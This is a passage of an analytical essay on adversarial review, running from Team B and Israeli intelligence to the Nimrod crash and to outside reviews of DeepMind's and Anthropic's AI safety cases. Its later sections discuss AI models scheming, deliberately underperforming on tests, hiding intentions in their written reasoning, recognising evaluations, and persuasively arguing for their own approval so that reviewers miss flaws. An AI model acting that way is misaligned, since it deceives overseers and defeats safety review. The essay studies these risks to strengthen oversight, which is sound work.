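The aducanumab case is encouraging evidence about the recognition rate. Biogen and much of FDA presented one side, wrote the briefing document together and framed the questions, and the committee still saw the problem. But any statistician could see that two identical trials had disagreed, and the members also had Massie's analysis. If an advocate had been able to hide the flaw, the committee would not have had such an obvious problem to discuss.

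A majority vote among several readers is more reliable than one reader's judgment if each reader is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Suppose each of eleven committee members has a 0.6 chance of recognising a real flaw once an objector has stated it. If their errors are independent, a majority recognises it about 75% of the time. If a brilliant reply from the advocate lowers each member's chance to 0.4, the majority's chance falls to about 25%, which is worse than asking one member alone. A reply that modestly sways each member can therefore have a much larger effect on the committee's decision.

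Committee members who all read the same file are unlikely to make independent errors, as with the vetoes at OpenAI. Voting seemed to help in the debate experiments, but those experiments don't settle how much error expert readers of a long safety case would share. Members would probably share a lot of error if they all asked the same AI system to summarise the case.

Aducanumab's committee did better partly because it had a second analysis of the trial data from someone who disagreed with the first. A committee on an AI system could go further by giving its members different material. Some would read the safety case, others the risk case, and a few only the raw test records. Each would write down a verdict before the group met. Only some members would then see a misleading explanation in the safety case before forming a view, although dividing the material would not help if the developer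 had arranged the test records too.

The committee could also let any single member demand a further test. With eleven independent members who each have a 0.4 chance of recognising the flaw, at least one would recognise it more than 99% of the time. However, if each member wrongly objects to 5% of sound systems, about 43% of sound systems would face an extra test. That may be tolerable if the test takes a week, but much less so if one objection can block a release.

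The judge may still not follow the committee's advice. In the earlier example with both rates at 0.9, approval raised the chance that a system is safe from 0.5 to 0.84. If the judge approves 12% of the systems that the committee correctly rejects, approval raises that chance only to 0.78. The 12% is roughly the share of unfavourable committee votes that FDA had departed from after a year.

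## Red-team review of intelligence estimates: Team B and the Israeli review unit

The committee on aducanumab read documents that Biogen and FDA had written for it. Intelligence services have sometimes gone further, giving a second group the raw evidence and asking whether it supports a different conclusion. In the best-known case, in 1976, a group called Team B used the CIA's data to write a rival account of Soviet nuclear strategy.

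### Why outsiders saw the CIA's data

Each year the CIA and other agencies gave the president a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet forces for nuclear war. In the mid-1960s these estimates forecast far too few missiles. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a historical chapter by the diplomat and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, lists the forecasts. The 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, when the actual number of launchers was 1,371. The 1966 estimate predicted 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976, when the actual number was 1,601. The forecasts were too low partly because the agencies assumed Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. A few years earlier, the agencies had made the opposite mistake and seen a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour that did not exist.

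The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed the estimates were still too low. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment the following year.

There were three B teams. Two dealt with the technical questions of Soviet missile accuracy and defence against low-flying aircraft. The third, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included retired generals, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the arms control agency.

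### A red team that wrote a "lawyer's brief"

Team B was open about its leanings. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the declassified text of its report, explains that the organisers deliberately picked analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that members agreed on the first day that their product would be a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including the assumption that Soviet military policy was fundamentally defensive. A week later Pipes said that if they reached a different interpretation, they should make the strongest possible case for it. The team had twelve weeks, which it described in its report as too short.

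A lawyer's brief can help a judge who also hears a good one from the other side, but the agencies' analysts were drafting a joint document rather than a brief. It was for departments that disagreed with each other, and its format left little room to discuss Soviet aims. Team B, the objector, also had the advantage in presenting its case. When the two sides met to argue, the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face famous and articulate opponents, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

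Team B also wanted a larger audience, and the CIA minutes for 2 December 1976 show its members discussing how to publish the report after an official had refused to declassify it. They considered articles without secret material and a freedom of information request. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report. Details reached the newspapers that month, and the Senate committee never found out who had leaked them.

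### What Team B concluded

Team B's main complaint was "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Satellite images showed how many missile silos there were but not what the missiles were for, and the estimators had relied on American ideas to infer their purpose. Team B relied instead on Soviet military writings, speeches and Russian history. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, that they wanted superiority over the United States, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

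Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging was reasonable, as the missile forecasts of the 1960s show, but the team's reasoning was weakest where evidence was missing. The official 1975 estimate gave the Soviet navy little chance of being able to track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on the problem and found it "difficult to understand" that no new detection system had appeared. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

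On this reasoning, seeing a system would confirm the threat, and not seeing one would also hint at it. The CIA text is more careful later, when it calls for a review by neutral scientists and says only that the chance of Soviet success was above zero. But a hurried reader could easily take away the more alarming version. One of the team's own members, General Daniel Graham, had warned at a September meeting against requiring intelligence to prove a negative.

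### Did the official estimate change?

*Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates Team B's report to 1 December 1976 and the official estimate to 21 December. Five days later, the New York Times carried a claim that Team B had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this incorrect. It found real give-and-take with the two technical teams but little with Pipes's team on the broader issues.

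The estimate had also begun to change before Team B existed. Team B itself quoted the 1975 edition, in which the estimators asked whether Soviet leaders might be seeking some form of nuclear superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sympathised with the team, thought events had pushed the estimators to give dissenters more space. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal CIA draft from that February, still left open whether to discard Team B's report or accept it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

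Opinion outside the agencies moved further. By early 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that the team's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes's account ten years on, reports that a defence secretary said anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment. Pipes presents Team B as one cause of this change. Its influence is hard to judge, since the Soviet build-up was visible to everyone and groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger were making the same case in public.

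### How accurate was Team B?

Some of Team B's forecasts could be checked easily. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. No submarine-detection system of the kind it suspected was ever found.

Soviet intentions are harder to check, but after the Cold War American researchers interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be, and that a 1968 Defence Ministry study had shown Moscow could not win one even by striking first. Much of the pressure to build more missiles came from the defence industry, and this led American analysts to exaggerate how aggressive the Soviets were. A History News Network article on the same interviews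 adds that Soviet officials felt insecure even when they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, because they thought the Americans had aggressive plans. Retired officials have reasons to remember themselves as peaceful, so this testimony is not conclusive.

Arms control researcher Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) draws on Soviet records and reaches a similar conclusion about capabilities. Podvig argues that even if the Soviet missile force could have threatened American silos, the outcome of an attack would have been too uncertain to gain Moscow much politically. His data also suggest that American intelligence overestimated what the missiles could do. This also counts against the technical team on accuracy, which believed that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate allowed. The Senate committee had praised the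 technical teams for a constructive exchange, but such an exchange can still move both sides towards the wrong answer.

*Team B*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes both Garthoff's later verdict that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms proved wrong and a scholar who thinks Russian sources show that the team was right on every key issue. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the team with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits at the CIA. The team's critics and defenders are partly judging different claims. The Soviet military did plan to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed, with shelters and hardened command posts, and Team B was right to take those plans seriously. But it wrongly inferred that Soviet leaders expected to win, and most of its guesses about particular weapons were wrong.

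### Should a red team be balanced?

The Senate committee criticised the procedure and deliberately did not rule on which side had been right about the Soviet Union. It said that the conclusion of the team on objectives was "predetermined" because the team represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. It recommended that future outside critics be broadly representative.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart thought the experiment was camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier, and that it had intimidated analysts with more balanced opinions. Moynihan replied that it makes sense to ask people who had disagreed with earlier estimates why those estimates had been too optimistic. He would have picked sceptics of the missile gap for a Team B in 1962. Wallop's objection was more awkward for the committee. He argued that nobody can judge the quality of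 an estimate without asking whether it is true.

Moynihan's argument about membership is the stronger one. A panel chosen to represent every opinion may produce the same compromise as the agencies did, and economic models of advocacy give good reasons to expect partisans to search harder. But those models include a partisan on each side and a judge who wants the truth. In 1976 the board that promoted the exercise already believed the estimates were too low, and it helped choose the people who would argue for that view. Nobody commissioned a second team to argue that the threat was smaller than the agencies thought. A balanced panel would have been one remedy, but a second partisan team with equally senior members would probably have been better.

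### Israel's permanent objector

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had been confident that they would not. Afterwards the army set up a small review unit inside military intelligence. People often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, described how the unit worked in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers criticise the analysts' reports and write papers arguing the contrary view. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that nobody expects. Their memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and to all the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot hold a paper back. Kuperwasser added that the unit picked experienced officers whom the analysts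 respected.

The unit was a small part of what reformers wanted. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) recounts that the official inquiry into the 1973 war blamed the dominance of military intelligence. The inquiry recommended a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry, an analysis unit in the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency), and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Most of these changes did not last. Fifty years later, military intelligence still had the leading role in national estimates, and the official objector was one of its own officers.

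### Four reported warnings in September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza and killed nearly 1,200 people. The Israeli army published parts of its internal inquiry in February 2025. By Roll's account, the inquiry found that military intelligence had believed Hamas was deterred and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. This belief kept officers from recognizing the signs of an attack that Hamas had been planning for years. Contrary information was available even in the last hours, but nobody used it to test the assumption. The domestic security service shared responsibility for Gaza, but having this second agency did not help because it made much the same mistake, as did the political leadership.

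The account of the review unit's warnings comes from the press. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by the television station Channel 12, which had obtained a letter by the unit's head. He wrote that he had sent two papers, on 21 and 26 September, to senior decision-makers in the army and the government. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. He also made this argument in a speech at an annual intelligence conference on 26 September, and again the next day in a discussion before the head of military intelligence.

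The letter dates from 3 December, two months after the attack, and its author had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. But he gave exact dates and said the papers had gone to many people, which would make a false claim easy to expose. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wrote in a late October 2023 post, which he soon deleted, that nobody had warned him of Hamas's intention to go to war. Both statements could be true if the papers reached his office and he did not read them as a warning.

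The warning was also less specific than it looks in hindsight. The officer had a theory about Hamas's motives but, according to this account, did not name a date or predict that thousands of men would cross the border. An intelligence chief who believed him would still have had to decide which troops to move and for how long.

Sensible people may also have discounted the papers because the unit's job was to disagree. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of an attack in any given month is 1%, and an objector warns of one in 80% of the months before an attack but also in 20% of quiet months. A warning should then raise a reader's estimate only to about 4%. If the objector warned in just 2% of quiet months, the same warning should raise it to about 29%. The unit's real rate of false alarms is not public, and without it nobody can say how much of the failure to respond was stubbornness.

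A company could at least keep such a record for whoever writes its dissent reports. Team B proposed a similar record for the intelligence agencies. Each major estimate would include an annex showing how the agencies' forecasts from the past two to ten years had turned out, written by analysts who had not made those forecasts.

It is unclear whether the army has given the review unit more staff or authority since the attack. The head of military intelligence resigned in 2024. In June 2025 Roll described Israel's efforts to deal with the structural causes as "very timid initial steps", partly because the government had been reluctant to set up an official commission of inquiry.

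### The house in Abbottabad

American law has encouraged red teams since December 2004, after intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, which the Act also calls red-team analysis. Agencies need to do this only "as appropriate", and the Act does not require anyone to respond to the red team's findings.

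In spring 2011 the CIA thought that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial, and nobody had a photograph of him there. Shortly before President Obama had to decide on a raid, the National Counterterrorism Center asked a few analysts who had not worked on the case to look for other explanations of the evidence.

Accounts of the debate differ slightly on the numbers. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and many others were near 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, because he thought the circumstantial evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. The red team's estimates went as low as 40%, or 30% in some accounts. Obama told his advisers that it was a coin toss and ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden on 2 May.

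The outcome was a single event, so it can't prove that 95% was a better estimate than 40%. In their 2015 analysis of the episode, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser were more concerned that the president found the spread of numbers confusing. Everyone was looking at essentially the same evidence, so the spread mostly reflected differences in judgement, and calling the odds fifty-fifty discarded much of the information in the estimates. A plain average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 would have been about 69%.

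An error by the red team was tolerable here because the raid was arguably worth trying even at 40%. Approving a dangerous AI system is different. If a judge requires 95% confidence that the system is safe, a competent red team that estimates 60% should be enough to stop approval, unless somebody can show where the red team went wrong.

### Do structured techniques help?

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts methods for criticising their own conclusions. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help to choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

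This idea is appealing because it discounts evidence that fits competing explanations equally well. In May 2023, for example, Hamas stayed out of a round of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza. Many Israelis took this as a sign that Hamas was deterred, but it would fit equally well with Hamas quietly preparing a larger attack, so it should count for very little in the table. The failure to find a Soviet submarine-detection system would also have counted for very little if Team B had insisted that a secret system was just as likely to leave no trace.

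Controlled tests have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 professionals, half with experience in intelligence, a series of reports about an explosion on an American battleship. Both groups gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they already favoured. Using the table reduced this bias among those without intelligence experience but not among those with it, who are the method's intended users.

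David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts on a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts used statistics about four fictional tribes to judge how likely a person was to belong to each. Those who were trained in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than those who worked in their own way, but better at judging which information was useful. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) later examined analysts' written working and found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence on whether the method reduced bias was mixed.

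Simple arithmetic did much better. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. A reviewing body could do this with its members' estimates with very little effort.

These experiments were small and used artificial problems, and a table may still be useful because it shows others how an analyst reached a conclusion. None of the experiments included an advocate trying to mislead the analysts. A skilled advocate would probably focus on what goes into the table. If the developer's AI system suggests the list of explanations and supplies most of the evidence, a reviewer can fill in every box correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

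### Which failure would a better advocate make worse?

In terms of the earlier formula, the Israeli unit's detection rate (*d*) was good enough, since it seems to have found the flaw, at least in outline, but the recognition rate (*r*) was close to zero. The people it had to convince already held the opposite view, so its objection could be defeated without a brilliant reply. Team B's readers were ready to believe it, and much of what they believed was false. False objections therefore succeeded, which corresponds to a high *f*.

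An AI system that argues for its own approval would make the Israeli failure worse. It could give the judge a fluent answer to every warning, including the true ones, and it would be defending the conclusion the company's managers already hoped for. A right to send memos directly to the judge protects against colleagues suppressing an objection, but not against the judge reading it and preferring the reply. Giving the objector the power to demand a further test, as suggested earlier for committee members, would help more.

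Giving the objector an equally persuasive AI system could instead repeat Team B's failure. Suppose the objector gets 81% of unsafe systems stopped, the same as when *d* and *r* were both 0.9, but also persuades the judge to reject 60% of safe ones. If half of all systems are safe to begin with, an approved system has a 0.68 chance of being safe, compared with 0.84 when the judge upholds no false objections. The company would also lose most of its safe systems, and would soon stop listening to the objector. False alarms are usually less harmful than a catastrophe, but they still do harm. Hart pointed out that the estimate Team B attacked could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

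Team B also suggests the opposite danger. Managers at an AI company who found their safety staff too cautious could copy the advisory board and appoint outside experts whose views they already knew. In this case they would choose people relaxed about the risk, give them full access and a short deadline, and call them a red team. Readers of the report would need to know who chose its authors and what those authors had said about the risk beforehand.

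## Outside review of safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and an independent adviser had signed it off. Outsiders have since reviewed a few safety cases for AI systems much more carefully, but none of those cases had an author more capable than its reviewers.

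### An adviser who had not read the reports

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel, most likely from an overflow during refuelling, had reached a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The danger had existed for more than a decade when work on the safety case began in 2001.

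BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of that work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. The project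 team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ should have caught this, but it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. BAE needed very little persuasive skill to get that approval. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

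BAE responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so some doubt about the source of the fuel was reasonable. That doubt does not extend to the unresolved hazards, which BAE's own work recorded.

In terms of the earlier formula, the adviser's detection rate was close to zero even though the author had not hidden the flaw well. QinetiQ was a separate company with plenty of engineers, but neither fact helped. A judge could guard against this with little effort by asking the adviser to list the unresolved hazards and the weakest steps in the argument, which is hard to do without reading the argument.

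### Would it help to call it a risk case?

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single document, unlike in Clymer and colleagues' later proposal. The regulator would own it, and the armed services would help maintain it instead of outsourcing the work to industry.

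He also wanted the document to be short and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role in writing it. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had known that the safety case existed. Nobody had asked the people there about it, though they knew the most about how the aircraft behaved after decades of use.

Not everyone adopted the new name. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from the military aviation regulator set up after the review, still uses the term "Air System Safety Case", though it covers the Nimrod failures. The name probably matters less than who writes the document and who checks it, because a team convinced that an aircraft is safe could fill in a risk case as carelessly as a safety case.

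Writing safety cases in-house would also help less with AI than it did with the Nimrod. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case were too far from those who used the aircraft. AI companies already write their own safety cases and are too close to their systems, which they know well and want to release.

### Six readers of DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two main premises:

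1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, including how people oversee it) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed that safety case. They had backgrounds in system safety, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which together came to roughly four person-months.

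Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody's first impression could influence the others. Together, these lists already contained many of the problems that the team later examined in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted problems more readily. When the team returned to the lists at the end, it found some good points that it had never developed, including that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A review could easily lose such objections if it kept only the ones that fitted its later structure.

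The team next worked out its own set of routes to severe harm, which it calls risk pathways, and developed four in detail. In some, a model directly causes a disaster, such as a large cyberattack. In others, today's model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits this. The first model could do so without any scheming if employees came to rely too much on AI. Leveson's main worry about safety cases was that reviewers would simply adopt the author's list of hazards, which this team avoided by starting from possible disasters.

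Two reviewers looked for defeaters by each taking one branch of the argument, examining every step and then criticising each other's work. The team also assessed how much weight to give each test result by considering whether the result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. It judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini could not match top humans at stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it could not do so in real use. The two people who did this work found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful.

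Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. A counter-case is a weaker claim than a risk case, because it can be right even if the system is safe. In the first counter-case, the team argued that behavioural tests could not show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed. In the second, they argued that experience of overseeing employees is a poor guide to overseeing AI, which works faster and can produce more than people can check. In the third, they objected that DeepMind had tested the product but given no evidence about the organisation and processes behind it.

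### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind's first premise depended on the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no case studies or data to support the claim about employees, only a short argument by analogy, and they offered two counterexamples.

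On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in Britain alone were about $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company needed stealth to cause this damage, because they had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed.

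CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents. A mistake that happens to get past the checks does not show that a saboteur could get past them at will, and a saboteur who failed might be caught before trying again. This reply is reasonable, but it is not enough to defend the premise as DeepMind stated it. An AI agent may make thousands of changes to a company's software, and if its failed attempts look like ordinary bugs, being caught may have few consequences for it. A model could then do serious damage with much less than top-human stealth, if it could recognise which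 systems mattered.

The CrowdStrike case therefore undermines an important step in DeepMind's argument, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. To show that, the reviewers would have needed evidence that the model could find and exploit such an opportunity.

### What DeepMind did not provide

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. They also did not know whether the case covered the model alone or the model together with its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls services such as Android and Search. The paper did not explain which teams would use the model or how anyone would supervise it.

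The reviewers also had no formal list of hazards, no target for acceptable risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. They spent much of their time building substitutes for these. They say that in a closer exchange they could have rejected the case early and asked for the information first.

DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the project began, and it could comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review does not report any reply to the criticisms.

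The comparison with safety-critical industries was somewhat harsh if the case was only a research paper. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit and praise DeepMind for publishing its tests. They also worry that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing safety cases. That is a danger, because a company that publishes nothing avoids this kind of review.

The review also came late, in April 2026. DeepMind had published the safety case in May 2025 and claimed that it would cover immediate successors to the model for four months. Outsiders who review a safety case this late can help improve the next one, but they cannot influence the original decision.

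### A staged search for doubts

Steve Barrett, who led the DeepMind review, had earlier worked on a more general method, described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends that challengers inside and outside the company search for defeaters with the explicit goal of finding flaws. The developer then ranks the defeaters by how likely each is to be valid, how badly it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. The developer deals with them in that order, by changing either the system or the safety case.

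One attempt to calculate how certain each component of an argument must be used a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all necessary and assumed to be independent. For the reader to be 95% confident in the conclusion, each component had to be 99.3% certain, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If each component were only 95% certain, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%. With 50 such components, each would have to be about 99.9% certain for the reader to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

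A reviewer may therefore have good reason to reject a long argument without finding a fatal flaw, because small doubts about many steps add up. Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate method, rejecting arguments on this ground gives some protection against a hidden-flaw advantage but also counts against sound arguments that need many steps.

The ranking stage is more exposed to a persuasive author. If an AI system makes the real flaw look unlikely to hold up under investigation, the developer will look into it last or run out of time before reaching it. The paper also suggests having language models play the experts who estimate the probabilities. That would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but it would be a poor safeguard if the same model had written the safety case.

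### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given its reviewers much more than DeepMind gave the six outsiders. In 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. It released two reviews with the report, one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR.

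METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review, samples of test data and some evidence about the models' capabilities. The reviewers also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend.

One of these assumptions concerned the reasoning the model writes out as it works. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them instead of giving them up. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's question led to the correction of a factual claim, although Anthropic had to find the evidence itself.

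A few months later, METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and described the work in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first draft to the revised report | About ten weeks | About three weeks |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
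| Main disagreement | The model might pursue bad aims without reasoning about them in writing | The model might recognise tests, which would make good results less reassuring |
| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Check for confidential material; no changes | Right to veto publication; one minor point reworded |
| METR's view of the overall conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |

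Neither review changed Anthropic's overall conclusion, though both changed the argument for it. In the second review, METR was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR added that it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A judge deciding whether to release a model would not have that evidence.

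A third review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), came in May and covered the risk that AI would automate research and development. The reviewers questioned Anthropic's use of staff surveys and thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the research itself.

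The internal stress-testing team had more access than an outside reviewer but less independence. Anthropic wrote that it largely agreed with both reviews of its 2025 report but did not endorse every concern. It published without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements. Readers could therefore see objections that a longer negotiation might have removed, which gives some protection against a persuasive author wearing down objectors in private.

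Anthropic's right to veto the 2026 review is more troubling, and METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, readers could have taken that as a bad sign, just as they could if a registered test had no reported result.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

All these reviewers reported what they found, but a detection rate also depends on how many flaws they missed. That number can be roughly estimated by comparing lists that two reviewers made separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so both reviewers missed about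 five.

The six separate readings of DeepMind's case were well suited to this calculation, but the calculation assumes that every flaw is about equally easy to find. If an AI system hid a flaw from both reviewers, the flaw would appear on neither list and would not change the estimate.

Most of the flaws in the reviewed safety cases were also not fatal in the sense the earlier formula requires. METR found significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning and still agreed with its conclusion. The reviewers of DeepMind's case showed that its argument was inadequate, but nobody knows whether its conclusion was false. Only the Nimrod case certainly had a fatal flaw, and its adviser did not look for it.

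Human authors also made the reviewers' work easier. DeepMind left terms undefined, omitted information that safety engineers expect and relied on a premise that a well-known software failure contradicted. It listed some of the defeaters itself. A more capable AI author could define every term, supply every expected document and avoid premises with well-known counterexamples. Reviewers using the same methods would then find fewer problems and might think the case was stronger, even if it contained a fatal flaw.

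These reviews give good reason to think that competent people with enough time can find important weaknesses in arguments by authors of roughly equal ability. That is encouraging for current safety cases, but the reviews are probably an optimistic guide to how well people could review a safety case by a far more capable author that was trying to avoid detection.

### Relying on tests that the developer ran

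Even a reviewer who can follow every step has to trust the evidence. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train its newer models. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

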